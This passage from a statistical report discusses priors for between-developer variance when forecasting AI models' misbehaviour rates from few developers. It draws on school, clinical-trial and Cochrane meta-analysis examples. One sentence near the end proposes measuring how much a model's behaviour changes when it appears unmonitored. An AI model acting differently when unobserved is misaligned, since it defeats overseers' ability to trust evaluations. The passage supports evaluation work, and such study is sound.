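In the 30-cluster case, the paper also tests a prior whose peak comes from a first analysis of the same data. The intervals became 17% narrower on average, but coverage fell from 95–96% to 92–93%. This is roughly what one would expect from using the data twice, since the prior added no new information and the narrower intervals were partly false precision.

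### Rules of thumb for the number of groups

Published minimums for the number of groups differ by up to a factor of ten. Oberpriller and colleagues report minimums of five or sometimes eight groups in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology, and 30 to 50 in sociology. They consider the ecologists' threshold arbitrary, and they knew of no systematic analysis supporting any of these numbers that tested how modeling the groups as fixed or random affects conclusions about the average effect.

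None of these numbers is a real threshold for estimating τ. With unlimited data per group, the relative standard error of the estimated τ² falls smoothly from 71% with five groups to 32% with 20 and 20% with 50, so an analyst has to decide how much error is tolerable. Five groups can be enough to estimate a mean or a slope, if the analyst uses REML and the right degrees of freedom.

Gomes suspects that ecologists often apply the rule of five to the wrong problem. The textbooks that Gomes quotes require at least five groups for estimating the variation between groups, but reviewers cite the rule against any model with fewer, even when the aim is only to estimate a slope. In the 50 most recent papers in the journal *Ecology*, Gomes counted 29 grouping factors treated as random, and only one had fewer than five groups.

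Forecasting the safety of a new developer depends directly on τ, so it is one of the problems the textbook advice was meant for. Six developers satisfy the rule of five, but the estimate of τ can still be poor, as it was in Browne and Draper's simulations with six schools.

### Fixed effects or random effects

Some statisticians would not estimate τ at all with so few groups. They would use fixed effects, which give each developer its own constant, estimated only from that developer's models, without assuming anything about how the constants are distributed. The alternative is to keep the hierarchical model, which treats developer effects as random draws, and choose the prior for τ carefully.

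Habit explains part of the disagreement. *Modeling Clustered Data with Few Clusters* (McNeish, 2015) cites reviews that found 94% of studies in psychology used multilevel models, compared with 3% in economics, where fixed effects are far more popular. McNeish compared small-sample methods across disciplines and concluded that fixed effects and Bayesian estimation clearly did better than some others.

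The argument for fixed effects is that six groups are too few to estimate τ, so an analyst should use a model that doesn't need it. Fixed effects can't produce a variance of zero, and they don't require the developers to follow a normal distribution. They also lose little precision when the question is about a developer in the data. In the earlier forecast for a known developer's next model, fixed effects give a standard deviation of 1.12 logits, compared with 1.06 to 1.11 for the hierarchical model.

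Defenders of random effects reply that fixed effects make an implicit assumption about τ. Gomes notes that a hierarchical model reduces to fixed effects when the variance between groups is infinite. Infinite variance between developers is implausible, so a prior that favors moderate values should be closer to the truth. Partial pooling also helps most with developers that have released only one or two models, because their own averages are very noisy.

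Advocates of fixed effects can answer that this replaces an extreme assumption with an arbitrary one. Browne and Draper's two priors were both meant to be uninformative, but with six schools, one gave intervals almost five times as long as the other. If the choice of prior determines the result, an analyst might do better to just describe the six developers.

That is a reasonable position for someone who only wants to compare the six developers. It doesn't help with a seventh, because a fixed-effects model has six constants and nothing that links them to a new developer's rate. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that fixed-effect estimates apply only to the groups in the data set, whereas a random-effects model has a distribution from which an analyst can draw hypothetical new groups. Taking the infinite variance literally would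 make every rate of misbehavior possible for the new developer. Gomes's table lists preventing inappropriate generalizations to unobserved groups as an advantage of fixed effects, and allowing generalizations to those groups as an advantage of random effects.

If the average of the six constants is used as the forecast for a seventh developer, its standard error understates the uncertainty. With 24 models and σ = 1, that standard error is only 0.20 logits, but it covers only the uncertainty about the average of these six developers. If τ = 1, the same average has a standard error of 0.46 as an estimate of the population mean, and the forecast also has to allow for the new developer's own distance from that mean.

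Oberpriller and colleagues propose starting with random effects however few groups there are, and switching to fixed effects if the software warns of a singular fit, which usually means it has estimated a variance as zero. In their simulations with temperature effects that varied between mountains, random effects gave a false positive for the average effect about 10% of the time when the fit was singular and 1% to 3% of the time otherwise. With fixed effects, the rate was at most 1%. They recommend this approach only for analysts who want an average effect and don't need estimates for individual groups.

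The compromise would work badly for a forecast about a new developer. Switching to fixed effects treats τ as infinite just when the data suggest it is small, and it gives the evaluator no forecast. An evaluator who needs one therefore has to keep random effects and justify a prior. A fixed-effects analysis of the existing developers is still a useful check on how much pooling has changed their estimates.

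### How closely the simulations resemble AI developers

Apart from J, how well the data determine τ² depends mainly on the ratio σ²/(nτ²), which compares the noise in each group's average with the real variation between groups. Results for six schools with 18 pupils each can therefore be relevant to six developers with three to ten models each. The ratio is 0.22 in Browne and Draper's main setting, and would be about the same for developers with four or five models each if τ equals σ. Gomes's setting with five sites and 30 trees is closer still to the AI case, with about six trees per site, unequal numbers and τ equal to σ. No AI developer has a number of models comparable to Oberpriller and colleagues' 200 plants per mountain. If τ is only half of σ, four models per developer give a ratio of 1, and AI data are less informative than the table of results for six schools would suggest.

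Unequal numbers of models per developer are probably a minor concern. When Browne and Draper gave their six schools between 5 and 38 pupils each, the coverage of the REML interval fell only from 80% to 79%.

The type of outcome matters more. Most of these simulations use normally distributed outcomes, whereas an AI test run either contains misbehavior or doesn't. REML is harder to define for yes-or-no outcomes and works less well. *Restricted maximum likelihood estimation in generalized linear mixed models* (2024) tests four versions of REML on yes-or-no outcomes and counts. They generally reduced the bias in the variance estimate, but non-negligible bias remained with 25 clusters of ten observations.

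Fast approximations can do much worse. Browne and Draper also simulated a survey of prenatal care in Guatemala, in which births were grouped by mother and mothers by community, with a true variance of 1 at each level. In the first simulated data set, the estimated variance between mothers was zero with one common approximation, 0.49 with a better one, and 0.92 with a Bayesian analysis. The problem should be milder for evaluators, because most mothers had only one or two births in the data, while an AI model usually has hundreds of test runs. It could return for models with two or fewer recorded incidents.

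The simulations also assume that observations from the same cluster are independent after accounting for the cluster's own effect. Successive models from one company often share data, code and training methods, so neighboring generations may resemble each other more than distant ones. Suppose that the deviations of neighboring generations from their developer's average have a correlation of 0.5, which falls to 0.25 two generations apart and 0.125 three apart. Four models then determine a developer's average about as well as two independent ones would. The four models also vary less among themselves than independent ones would, so the analyst underestimates σ and subtracts too little noise. Together, these effects add 0.35 to the estimate of τ² on average when σ = 1, and the estimate of a true τ of 0.5 would typically be about 0.8.

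Finally, the simulations draw every cluster independently, while real developers share staff and methods. If two of the six developers are near duplicates, the evaluator has closer to five independent draws, which widens the interval for τ.

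## How results change when small data sets are re-analysed under different priors

An evaluator who needs a forecast for a developer outside the data has to put a prior on τ, and data from six developers can do little to correct a bad prior. Statisticians have studied how much the choice of prior matters by fitting the same small data set under different priors. Most of their examples come from schools and clinical trials, with between two and eight groups.

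### Uniform and inverse-gamma priors

The flat prior discussed earlier is uniform on τ, either without limit or up to some high bound. Gelman recommends starting with it unless there are fewer than about five groups. It pushes estimates of τ upwards. Suppose the true values of τ are spread evenly between zero and some bound. An analyst who uses that distribution as the prior gets estimates that are right on average. If the analyst removes the bound, every estimate also averages over values above it and therefore rises.

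The usual default used to be an inverse-gamma prior on τ², with density proportional to

(τ²)^(−a−1) × exp(−b/τ²)

The argument for the inverse-gamma prior was computational. Given the other parameters, the distribution of τ² is also inverse-gamma, so a sampling program can draw from it directly. The example manuals for BUGS, an early program for Bayesian analysis, set the prior's parameters a and b to 0.001 to make it vague. Gelman shows that writing the model slightly differently makes a wider family of priors equally convenient, so computation is no longer much of a reason to choose the inverse-gamma.

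Whether an inverse-gamma prior is vague depends on the units. With a = b = 1, it puts 94% of its probability on values of τ between 0.5 and 5. Using this prior in logits means assuming that developers differ a lot, since only 2% of the probability is on τ below 0.5. Using it for an exam scored from 200 to 800, where schools could easily differ by ten points, means assuming that schools barely differ.

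### Priors that are highest at zero

Gelman's alternative is the half-t family, with density proportional to

(1 + τ²/(νA²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

The scale A sets roughly how large τ is likely to be, and the degrees of freedom ν set how quickly the density falls beyond that. The prior is half-Cauchy when ν = 1 and approaches the half-normal as ν grows. Gelman calls such a prior weakly informative when the analyst deliberately makes it vaguer than their actual knowledge, for example by setting A slightly above the values they expect.

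Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014), in *Penalising model component complexity*, derive a different prior from explicit principles. The analyst first names a base model, the simplest version of the model, which here is τ = 0 (all developers alike). The next step is to measure how far a model with positive τ is from the base model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the information lost when one distribution stands in for another. For normally distributed group effects, this distance turns out to be τ itself, up to a constant. If the prior density falls at a constant rate as the distance grows, the result is an exponential distribution:

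p(τ) = λ exp(−λτ), with λ = −ln(α)/U

Simpson and colleagues' penalised-complexity prior is an exponential distribution on τ, the between-developer standard deviation. The analyst sets its rate, λ, by choosing a high value U and the probability α that τ exceeds U. For example, a 5% chance that τ exceeds 2 gives λ = 1.5 and a prior median of 0.46.

They also say that a prior "forces overfitting" if its density is zero at the base model, because the posterior will then give the base model almost no support even when it is true. Inverse-gamma priors force overfitting in this sense.

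Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, object that notions such as "base model" and "overfitting prior" are conceptual rather than mathematical. They fear that the method does little more than extend a first-guess prior into a larger family. The choice of base model is debatable for AI developers. *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors* (2023), which presents a later variant, also treats zero variation between groups as the simplest case, but hardly anyone believes that all companies' models misbehave at exactly the same rate. A prior that peaks at zero is therefore easier to defend here as a preference for simple models than as a statement of belief.

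The penalized estimator of Chung and colleagues corresponds to a gamma prior with shape 2, whose density rises from zero in proportion to τ. In a 2018 blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters*, Gelman recalls having thought that only point estimates need such a prior, since a full Bayesian analysis averages over the whole posterior instead of picking its highest point. He then suggests that zero-excluding priors could help in full Bayesian analysis too. Sampling can be slow when much of the posterior lies close to zero, and analysts then have to rewrite the model in a different form. A prior that firmly excludes zero might make the rewrite unnecessary, though a weak gamma prior would not be enough. With few developers, a very wide gamma prior could also do harm, because it is close to a flat prior on τ², which gave the widest of the intervals compared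 earlier.

### How much probability the tails hold

*On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) gives medians and 95th percentiles for the main families of priors. The last column of the table rescales each prior so that its median is 1.

| Prior | Density, up to a constant | Median | 95th percentile | 95th percentile if the median is 1 |
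|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | exp(−τ²/(2A²)) | 0.67A | 1.96A | 2.9 |
| Exponential, A = 1/λ | exp(−τ/A) | 0.69A | 3.0A | 4.3 |
| Half-t, ν = 3 | (1 + τ²/(3A²))^(−2) | 0.76A | 3.2A | 4.2 |
| Half-Cauchy | (1 + τ²/A²)^(−1) | A | 12.7A | 12.7 |

A half-normal prior with a scale of one logit gives a 5% chance that τ exceeds 1.96. At that value, 95% of developers have odds of misbehavior within a factor of about 47 of the median developer's, a wide but not absurd range. A half-Cauchy prior with the same scale gives a 5% chance that τ exceeds 12.7. If the median developer's models misbehaved in 2% of runs, a τ of 12.7 would mean that about 41% of developers had rates below 0.1% and another 20% had rates above 99.9%.

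As a reference point, Röver and colleagues note that rates spread evenly between 0% and 100% have a standard deviation of 1.81 on the logit scale. An evaluator may well consider that much variation between developers implausible, but a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 gives a 32% chance that τ is even larger. A half-normal prior with the same scale gives a 7% chance.

### Eight schools and three schools

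The best-known example of results changing with the prior comes from experiments on coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college entrance exam. Eight schools each estimated how many points their coaching program added. The standard deviation of the true effects across schools is τ, and Gelman considers 100 points a realistic upper limit for it.

The data only weakly distinguish between values of τ below about 10. The likelihood, calculated from the eight published estimates and their standard errors, is highest at τ = 0. It is still 80% as high at τ = 5 and 40% as high at τ = 10, but only 5% as high at τ = 20.

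Gelman fitted the model under three priors that were all meant to be uninformative. Under the uniform prior, most of the posterior lay below 20 points, with a slight tail above, which Gelman judged reasonable. Under the inverse-gamma prior with a = b = 1, the posterior had almost the same shape as the prior. Nearly all of that prior lies between 0.5 and 5, where the likelihood hardly changes, so the data had almost no influence on the posterior. The inverse-gamma prior with a = b = 0.001 has an even sharper peak near zero and distorted the posterior further.

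The effect an analyst would report to a school depends on τ, the between-school standard deviation. The largest estimated effect was 28 points, with a standard error of 15. Partial pooling reduces that estimate to about 8 points if τ is 1, which is almost the same as the average for all schools, and to about 14 if τ is 10.

Gelman also points out that the 0.001 prior would look the flattest of the three if the plots used log τ instead of τ. An analyst can't tell whether a prior is vague from how flat it looks, since the same prior can look flat on one scale and sharply peaked on another.

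Gelman found that inverse-gamma priors forced τ towards zero, while Polson and Scott complain that they pull it away from zero. Both can happen, because the prior density is zero at τ = 0 and peaks at a positive value that depends on the parameters a and b. When both are 0.001, the peak is at τ = 0.045, which is practically zero on a scale of exam points. In Polson and Scott's example, both are 0.5, which puts the peak at 0.71, and their simulated data favored values much closer to zero.

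Gelman then repeated the analysis with only the first three schools. With a uniform prior, the posterior had an extremely long upper tail. Calculating it from the three published results gives a 14% chance that τ exceeds 100 points and a 5% chance that it exceeds about 285, although the largest possible difference between schools' effects is about 300 points. The likelihood is again highest at zero, so the data don't favour such large values, but three schools are too few to rule them out.

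Gelman's remedy was a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25, a bit higher than the value expected for τ. It cuts the posterior probability that τ exceeds 100 to about 0.5%, and lowers the 95th percentile from 285 to 44 and the median from about 23 to 11. A half-normal prior with the same scale would give a 95th percentile of about 36, so most of the improvement here comes from having a sensible scale at all.

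Five to eight developers fall between these two examples. A uniform prior is unlikely to perform as badly as it did with three schools, but the eight-schools example matches only the upper end of the five-to-eight range, and Gelman worries about the uniform prior's tail when there are four or five groups.

An analyst with several variances to estimate can also use the data to help choose the prior's scale. In the experiment with nine sources of variation, Gelman gave all nine standard deviations the same half-Cauchy prior and estimated its scale as 1.8, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.1. Compared with separate uniform priors, this made the upper ends of the intervals much lower and barely changed most of the medians. An evaluator who has measured nine kinds of misbehavior could do the same with nine values of τ. The gain would probably be smaller, because all nine would come from the same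 six developers. If a developer that does badly on one behavior tends to do badly on the others, some of the information in the nine values is redundant.

### The half-Cauchy and its critics

Polson and Scott make a separate case for the half-Cauchy prior, based on how accurately it estimates the group effects. They hold the true effects fixed and calculate the average squared error of the estimates over many hypothetical data sets. Their benchmark is the James–Stein estimator, which pulls all the estimates towards a common point. With at least three groups, its total squared error is lower on average than that of the raw group averages, whatever the true effects are.

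With 7 and with 15 groups, the half-Cauchy prior performed about as well as the James–Stein estimator, and better when the true effects were close to zero. Some related priors did even better near zero but were less accurate elsewhere. Polson and Scott conclude that the half-Cauchy is a sensible middle ground, but acknowledge that there is no "iron-clad" reason to prefer it.

A criterion based on known developers gives good evidence about those developers but very little about a new one. If a developer's average has a noise variance of 0.25, the pooling weight on that average is 0.990 when τ = 5 and 0.9999 when τ = 50. Both values barely change the estimate, so the criterion hardly penalizes a prior that gives τ = 50 substantial probability. However, the forecast for a new developer is ten times wider with τ = 50 than with τ = 5.

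Simpson and colleagues repeated the comparison for seven groups with their exponential prior. With U = 5 and α = 0.01, the errors were almost identical to those under the half-Cauchy. With U = 1, the prior did worse than no pooling when the true effects were large. They conclude that the half-Cauchy's heavy tail matters less for accuracy than its non-zero density at τ = 0.

By 2018 Gelman and colleagues had moved on from the half-Cauchy and favored a half-normal prior with scale 1. The blog post lists the priors they had used over the years, from uniform through half-Cauchy and folded t, but doesn't argue for the change. In 2006 Gelman had preferred the half-Cauchy to the half-normal because its gently sloping tail lets the data dominate when they clearly point to a large τ. Röver and colleagues, who also mostly use half-normal priors, say the half-normal is popular partly because its shape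 is simple and familiar, it is nearly flat close to zero, its upper tail falls reasonably quickly, and it is numerically stable. A scale of 1 makes sense only in units where 1 is a fairly large value, as it is for logits but not for exam points.

A half-normal prior can pull the estimate of τ down too far when the analyst has set its scale too low. Simpson and colleagues report that priors with Gaussian tails performed badly when the true model was moderately far from the base model, while exponential and half-Cauchy tails gave similar results. Suppose the averages of six developers have a standard deviation of 2 logits and a noise variance of 0.25, so that REML estimates τ as 1.94, but the analyst expected much less variation and chose a prior with a median of 0.34. The posterior for τ peaks at 1.20 with a half-normal prior, 1.46 with an exponential and 1.60 with a half-Cauchy. At a τ of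 1.20, 95% of developers have odds within a factor of about 10 of the median, and at 1.60 the factor is 23.

An exponential prior or a half-t prior with three or four degrees of freedom is a reasonable compromise for an evaluator who is unsure of the scale. Neither gives much weight to a τ of 12.

### Four heart-failure trials

Röver and colleagues work through a meta-analysis by Anker and colleagues (2018) of four trials, in which 839 patients with heart failure and iron deficiency received either an iron treatment or a placebo. The outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of the treatment group's rate of hospital admission or death to the placebo group's rate, so negative values favor the treatment. The four estimates are −0.82, −0.39, 0.09 and −0.14, with standard errors of 0.36, 0.30, 0.83 and 1.28. The average of four models in the running example has a standard error of 0.5, so the two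 larger trials are a little more precise than that average and the two smaller ones are less precise.

The table shows how the results vary with the prior. The half-Cauchy and exponential priors have the same median as the half-normal with scale 0.5.

| Prior for τ | τ, median and 95% interval | Mean effect and 95% interval | 95% interval for a new trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.25 | 0.15 (0 to 0.44) | −0.50 (−1.01 to 0.01) | −1.18 to 0.20 |
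| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.24 (0 to 0.75) | −0.49 (−1.10 to 0.15) | −1.49 to 0.56 |
| Half-normal, scale 1.0 | 0.34 (0 to 1.17) | −0.48 (−1.24 to 0.35) | −1.89 to 1.02 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.34 | 0.19 (0 to 0.77) | −0.49 (−1.09 to 0.13) | −1.44 to 0.50 |
| Exponential, mean 0.49 | 0.21 (0 to 0.82) | −0.49 (−1.11 to 0.15) | −1.50 to 0.57 |
| Uniform | 0.46 (0 to 2.52) | −0.47 (−1.68 to 0.91) | −3.05 to 2.30 |

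The estimated mean effect hardly depends on the prior. The prior affects it only through the weights of the four trials, and two of them carry about 90% of the weight when τ is small. A larger τ makes the weights more equal, but even fully equal weights would move the mean only to −0.32.

The forecast for a new trial depends directly on τ. Raising the scale of the half-normal prior from 0.25 to 1.0 makes the prediction interval 2.1 times as wide. At 0.25, the interval runs from a 69% reduction in the event rate to a 22% increase. At 1.0, it runs from an 85% reduction to a near tripling. Under the uniform prior, the upper limit is a tenfold increase, which is clinically implausible.

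Changing the prior's family while keeping its median fixed made very little difference. The intervals for a new trial under the half-normal, exponential and half-Cauchy priors differ in width by at most about 7%. The half-Cauchy interval is the narrowest, because a half-Cauchy with that median puts more probability close to zero, and the four trials give little support to the huge values in its tail. Röver and colleagues found the same pattern in a second meta-analysis of four trials, on exercise and respiratory infections. They conclude that the scale of the prior matters much more than its shape, though they leave open how generally this holds.

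It probably wouldn't hold with two groups, or for the most extreme percentiles. Before any data come in, the 95% interval for a new group is three times as wide under a half-Cauchy prior as under a half-normal prior with the same median. An evaluator who cares about a 1-in-1,000 chance of a very bad developer should check the prior's family as well as its scale.

Röver and colleagues suggest a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 when each trial compares a treatment with a control on a logarithmic scale, and 1.0 for raw rates. Researchers design trials to estimate treatment effects reliably, not to have similar rates in the placebo group, so placebo rates should vary more than treatment effects do. A developer's rate of misbehavior is a raw rate, so 1.0 is the closer precedent.

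Their example of a raw rate is also closer to the AI problem than the heart-failure trials are. In four trials of treatments for ulcerative colitis, between 6% and 15% of patients on placebo recovered. Under a half-normal prior with scale 1.0, the forecast for a fifth trial has a median of 11% and a 95% interval from 3% to 34%. (The next question is whether past variance estimates can justify such a scale, which takes a larger collection of data sets.)

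### Checking how far the prior determines the answer

The most direct way to check how much the prior matters is to refit the model with different priors. Röver and colleagues halve and double the prior's scale, then try other families of distributions with the same median. An evaluator should do this for the quantity being forecast, because someone who looked only at the mean effect in the heart-failure trials would conclude that the prior doesn't matter.

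Plotting the prior and posterior for τ together shows how much the data add. In the heart-failure example, the half-normal prior with scale 0.25 has a 95th percentile of 0.49, and the posterior's upper limit is 0.44, so the data add almost nothing. With scale 1.0, the prior's 95th percentile is 1.96 and the posterior's upper limit is 1.17. The four trials contain some evidence against large values of τ, but almost none about which small value is right. Röver and colleagues also analyze two trials of drugs given after liver transplants in children. By themselves, those data are compatible with any τ from zero to 10 or 20, and the posterior is very similar to the prior.

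Changing the prior shows whether the data are weak, because a posterior based on weak data will move with it. A posterior that resembles the original prior isn't proof of weak data, since the analyst may have guessed well.

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, automate a small version of this check. They raise the prior density to a power α close to 1 and measure how much the posterior changes. An α above 1 strengthens the prior, and an α below 1 weakens it. For a half-normal prior, this changes the scale from A to A/√α, so a scale of 0.5 becomes 0.25 with α = 4 and 1.0 with α = ¼. For an exponential prior, it multiplies the rate λ by α.

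The R package priorsense estimates how the posterior would change under a different prior without refitting the model. A Bayesian program represents the posterior by several thousand random draws of the parameters. The package gives each draw a weight of p(τ)^(α−1), where p(τ) is the prior density at that draw's value of τ. The weighted draws then approximate the posterior under a prior proportional to p(τ)^α. This works only for modest changes to the prior, and the package warns the user when the weights become unreliable.

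The package then calculates how quickly the posterior moves as α changes, and treats a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a bell-shaped posterior, a value of 0.05 means that the mean shifts by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. Applying the same procedure to the likelihood helps find the cause. If the posterior is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, they probably conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but hardly at all to the likelihood, the data are probably weak.

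In a hierarchical model, the analyst should scale the prior on τ but not the normal distribution of the developer effects, because scaling both would change the effects twice, possibly in opposite directions. Kallioinen and colleagues also warn that scaling the likelihood imitates having more observations in each group, not more groups. For an evaluator, this is like testing more models from the same six companies. The check can't show what a seventh company would add, so it misses the main reason τ is uncertain.

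The method can miss prior sensitivity in two other ways. A uniform density raised to any power is still uniform, so the package would report no prior sensitivity for the three-schools analysis with its 5% chance of τ above 285. It also tests only small changes. In a re-analysis of infections in 50 children, one badly chosen prior triggered a warning for the variance parameter but not for the treatment effects, which also differed from the results under more reasonable priors. Refitting with quite different priors is more work but would catch both problems, and it takes minutes with data from six developers.

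Kallioinen and colleagues stress that analysts should not keep adjusting the prior until the warnings stop. With six developers, a warning about τ may just describe the data accurately.

### Whether dependence on the prior discredits the analysis

A skeptic can fairly say that if two defensible priors give intervals that differ by a factor of two, the analyst is reporting an opinion, and that it would be better to estimate τ from the data and use that estimate.

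In the heart-failure trials, the four estimates differ by less than expected from their standard errors, so REML estimates τ as zero. Treating that as the true value gives a mean effect of −0.51, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.08 for both the mean effect and the effect in a new trial. A reader of this plug-in analysis would conclude that the treatment works and would work in any future trial of this kind. Every Bayesian analysis in the table gives a wider interval for a new trial, and all of those intervals include zero.

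A Bayesian would get the plug-in result from a prior that puts all its probability on τ = 0. That is a much stronger assumption than a half-normal prior with scale 0.25, and hardly anyone would defend it if an analyst proposed it openly. It gets less scrutiny because a program produces the zero and nobody has to write it down beforehand.

One non-Bayesian convention in meta-analysis is to calculate the interval for a new study using a t distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom. With four trials, the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the interval becomes −1.45 to 0.43. This is much more sensible, and close to the Bayesian result with a half-normal scale of 0.5. But the extra width comes entirely from the multiplier, as the estimate of τ is still zero. It is hard to say what belief about τ this convention corresponds to, or how an evaluator who knew something about AI companies should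 adjust it.

This reply shows that the alternatives also rest on assumptions, but it doesn't show that any particular prior is right. Simpson and colleagues are scathing about the common shortcut of copying a prior from an earlier paper on a similar problem. They describe this as delegating the choice to another researcher, whose prior may not suit the new problem. A half-normal prior with scale 0.5 that suits drug trials won't necessarily suit companies that train AI models.

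Röver and colleagues think sensitivity to the prior is a concern only if the analyst has not justified that prior convincingly. They also warn that readers given many alternative results may pick the one they like. If the analyst is unsure about the scale, they prefer to include that uncertainty in a single prior. A half-t prior does this. With four degrees of freedom, it is equivalent to a half-normal prior whose scale is uncertain by about 50%. The half-Cauchy corresponds to a scale so uncertain that it has no finite average, which overstates the uncertainty of anyone who understands the logit scale.

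For a forecast that others will use to make decisions, it seems better to fix a main prior in advance and also publish the results for half and double its scale. Readers who disagree about how much developers differ can then see which forecast follows from their own view.

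## Priors built from large collections of earlier variance estimates

Data from six developers can't determine τ precisely, but an analyst can look at how large τ was in many similar problems. If most comparable data sets had values between 0.1 and 0.6, a value of 3 in the next one would be surprising, and the prior can give it little probability. Röver and colleagues describe past analyses as draws from a population, each with its own τ, and the prior as the distribution of τ in that population.

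Medical statisticians have gone furthest in building priors from earlier variance estimates because they have thousands of published meta-analyses to draw on. In a meta-analysis, each study corresponds to a developer, and τ is the spread of the true treatment effects between studies.

### Learning the distribution of τ

A prior based on a histogram of published estimates of τ would mix real variation in τ with estimation error, because most of those estimates are very poor. Röver (2017), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*, reports that 57% of the estimates in one large collection were exactly zero.

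Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, instead add a level to the model. If y_jk is the result of study j in meta-analysis k, and v_jk is its noise variance, then

y_jk ~ Normal(μ_k, τ_k² + v_jk), τ_k ~ half-normal(A), A ~ uniform(0, 10)

The analyst fits all the meta-analyses at once. A meta-analysis with two small studies has an almost flat likelihood for its τ_k, so it hardly affects the estimate of the scale A. To get a prior for a new problem, the analyst draws a value of A from its posterior, draws a τ from the half-normal distribution with that scale, and repeats this many times. The analyst needs the result and standard error of every study, so a list of published τ estimates isn't enough.

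Röver, Sturtz and colleagues give an example that uses 40 meta-analyses with 131 studies, none of which appears twice. The estimated scale is 0.22, and the resulting prior for τ has a median of 0.14 and a 99th percentile of 0.66. A half-normal distribution with a scale of exactly 0.22 would have a 99th percentile of 0.57. The prior has a longer tail because 40 meta-analyses leave some uncertainty about the scale. They advise analysts who simplify such a prior for general use to err towards larger values, since underestimating τ usually does more harm than overestimating it.

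### Thousands of medical meta-analyses

The best-known priors of this kind come from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large library of medical evidence reviews. In *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application*, Turner, Jackson and colleagues (2014) analyzed 14,886 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes, covering 77,237 studies. At least half of the meta-analyses had three studies or fewer. The treatment effect is a log odds ratio, the logit of the event rate in the treatment group minus the logit in the control group.

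A log-normal distribution for τ² fitted these data much better than an inverse-gamma. A 2012 paper by the same group gave distributions for nine broad settings. The later paper gives 80, one for each combination of 16 outcome types and five comparison types. The table converts some of them from τ² to τ. All rows except the first are for drugs compared with a placebo or other control.

| Outcome | Mean and standard deviation of ln τ² | Median τ | 95% range for τ |
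|---|---|---|---|
| All settings together | −2.56, 1.74 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 1.53 |
| Death from any cause | −3.95, 1.34 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.52 |
| Withdrawal from the study | −2.99, 1.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 1.23 |
| Adverse events | −1.87, 1.52 | 0.39 | 0.09 to 1.74 |
| Biological markers, split into high and low | −1.77, 1.52 | 0.41 | 0.09 to 1.83 |

The variance τ² is about eight times as large for adverse events and pain as for deaths. Turner and colleagues had expected more variation in outcomes that depend on someone's judgment. For biological markers, they suggest that studies may also have used different cutoffs between high and low. AI evaluators also have to choose cutoffs, for example between a misleading answer and a lie. If one evaluator applies the same rule to every developer's models, the choice of rule doesn't create false differences between developers, but merging results from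 evaluators who use different rules could.

Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015), in *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, derived priors for the between-study variance τ² from 6,492 meta-analyses of continuous outcomes, such as symptom scores. A t distribution with five degrees of freedom fitted ln τ² best. The general prior has a median τ of 0.18 and a 95% range from 0.014 to 2.3, in units of the standard deviation of patients' scores.

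One bad source can distort the estimate for a category with few meta-analyses. Rhodes and colleagues found that the variance for cancer was ten times that for cardiovascular disease, but only 24 of their meta-analyses concerned cancer, and they suspect that a single review of low-quality studies produced most of the difference.

An evaluator can't use these numbers directly for AI developers, since raw rates, such as rates of misbehavior, probably vary more than treatment effects do. A treatment effect is a difference between two groups in the same study, so anything that raises the event rate equally in both groups cancels out. Panaro, Röver and Friede (2026), in *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis*, used over 3,000 Cochrane meta-analyses to study how treatment effects differ between two subgroups of patients,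 such as men and women. For odds ratios, they recommend a half-normal prior on τ with scale 0.4 for the treatment effect and 0.07 for the difference in treatment effect between subgroups. A smaller τ would also be plausible if an evaluator measured how much each model's behavior changes when it appears to be unmonitored, since that change is also a difference.

### How much the learned priors narrow the intervals

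The table compares 95% intervals for the average effect under a vague or default prior with those under a learned prior. The two examples from Panaro and colleagues concern whether intravenous iron helps men with heart failure more than women. The first uses all six available trials, and the second uses only the four largest.

| Data | Vague or default prior | Learned prior | Reduction in width |
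|---|---|---|---|
| Four trials of drugs after coronary stenting, odds ratio (Turner and colleagues) | 0.03 to 2.18 | 0.23 to 0.92 | 68% |
| Four trials of exercise for depression, standardized difference (Rhodes and colleagues) | −1.04 to 2.38 | −0.04 to 1.47 | 56% |
| Six trials of iron, ratio of rate ratios (Panaro and colleagues) | 1.05 to 1.86 | 1.14 to 1.70 | 30% |
| Four trials of iron, ratio of rate ratios (Panaro and colleagues) | 0.95 to 1.84 | 1.09 to 1.66 | 36% |

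(The default is a uniform prior on τ from 0 to 5 in the first two rows and a half-normal with scale 0.5 in the others. Widths for ratios are on the log scale.)

The interval for τ narrows more, from 0.14–4.3 to 0.03–0.97 in the stenting example. In two of the four rows, the learned prior also changes the conclusion, because the interval for the ratio no longer includes 1.

Learned priors can make results look less certain. Turner and colleagues also re-analyzed four trials of acupuncture for cocaine dependence, where the usual estimate of τ is zero. Treating that zero as true gives an interval for the odds ratio of 0.78 to 1.55, and the learned prior widens it to 0.71 to 1.94.

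Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses new treatments, has adopted such priors for questions with three or four studies. Sturtz, Lilienthal and Bender (2025), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis with empirical heterogeneity priors generated from IQWiG reports*, recalculated 437 of the institute's earlier meta-analyses of that size. The conclusion stayed the same in 83%. In 11%, the new method changed the conclusion about whether the treatment has an effect, and in 41 of those 47 cases it found an effect where the old method had found none.

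The new intervals in these examples are narrower and more decisive, but the comparisons can't show whether they are more accurate, because nobody knows the true effects. Their accuracy depends on whether the new problem resembles the old ones.

### The size and choice of the reference set

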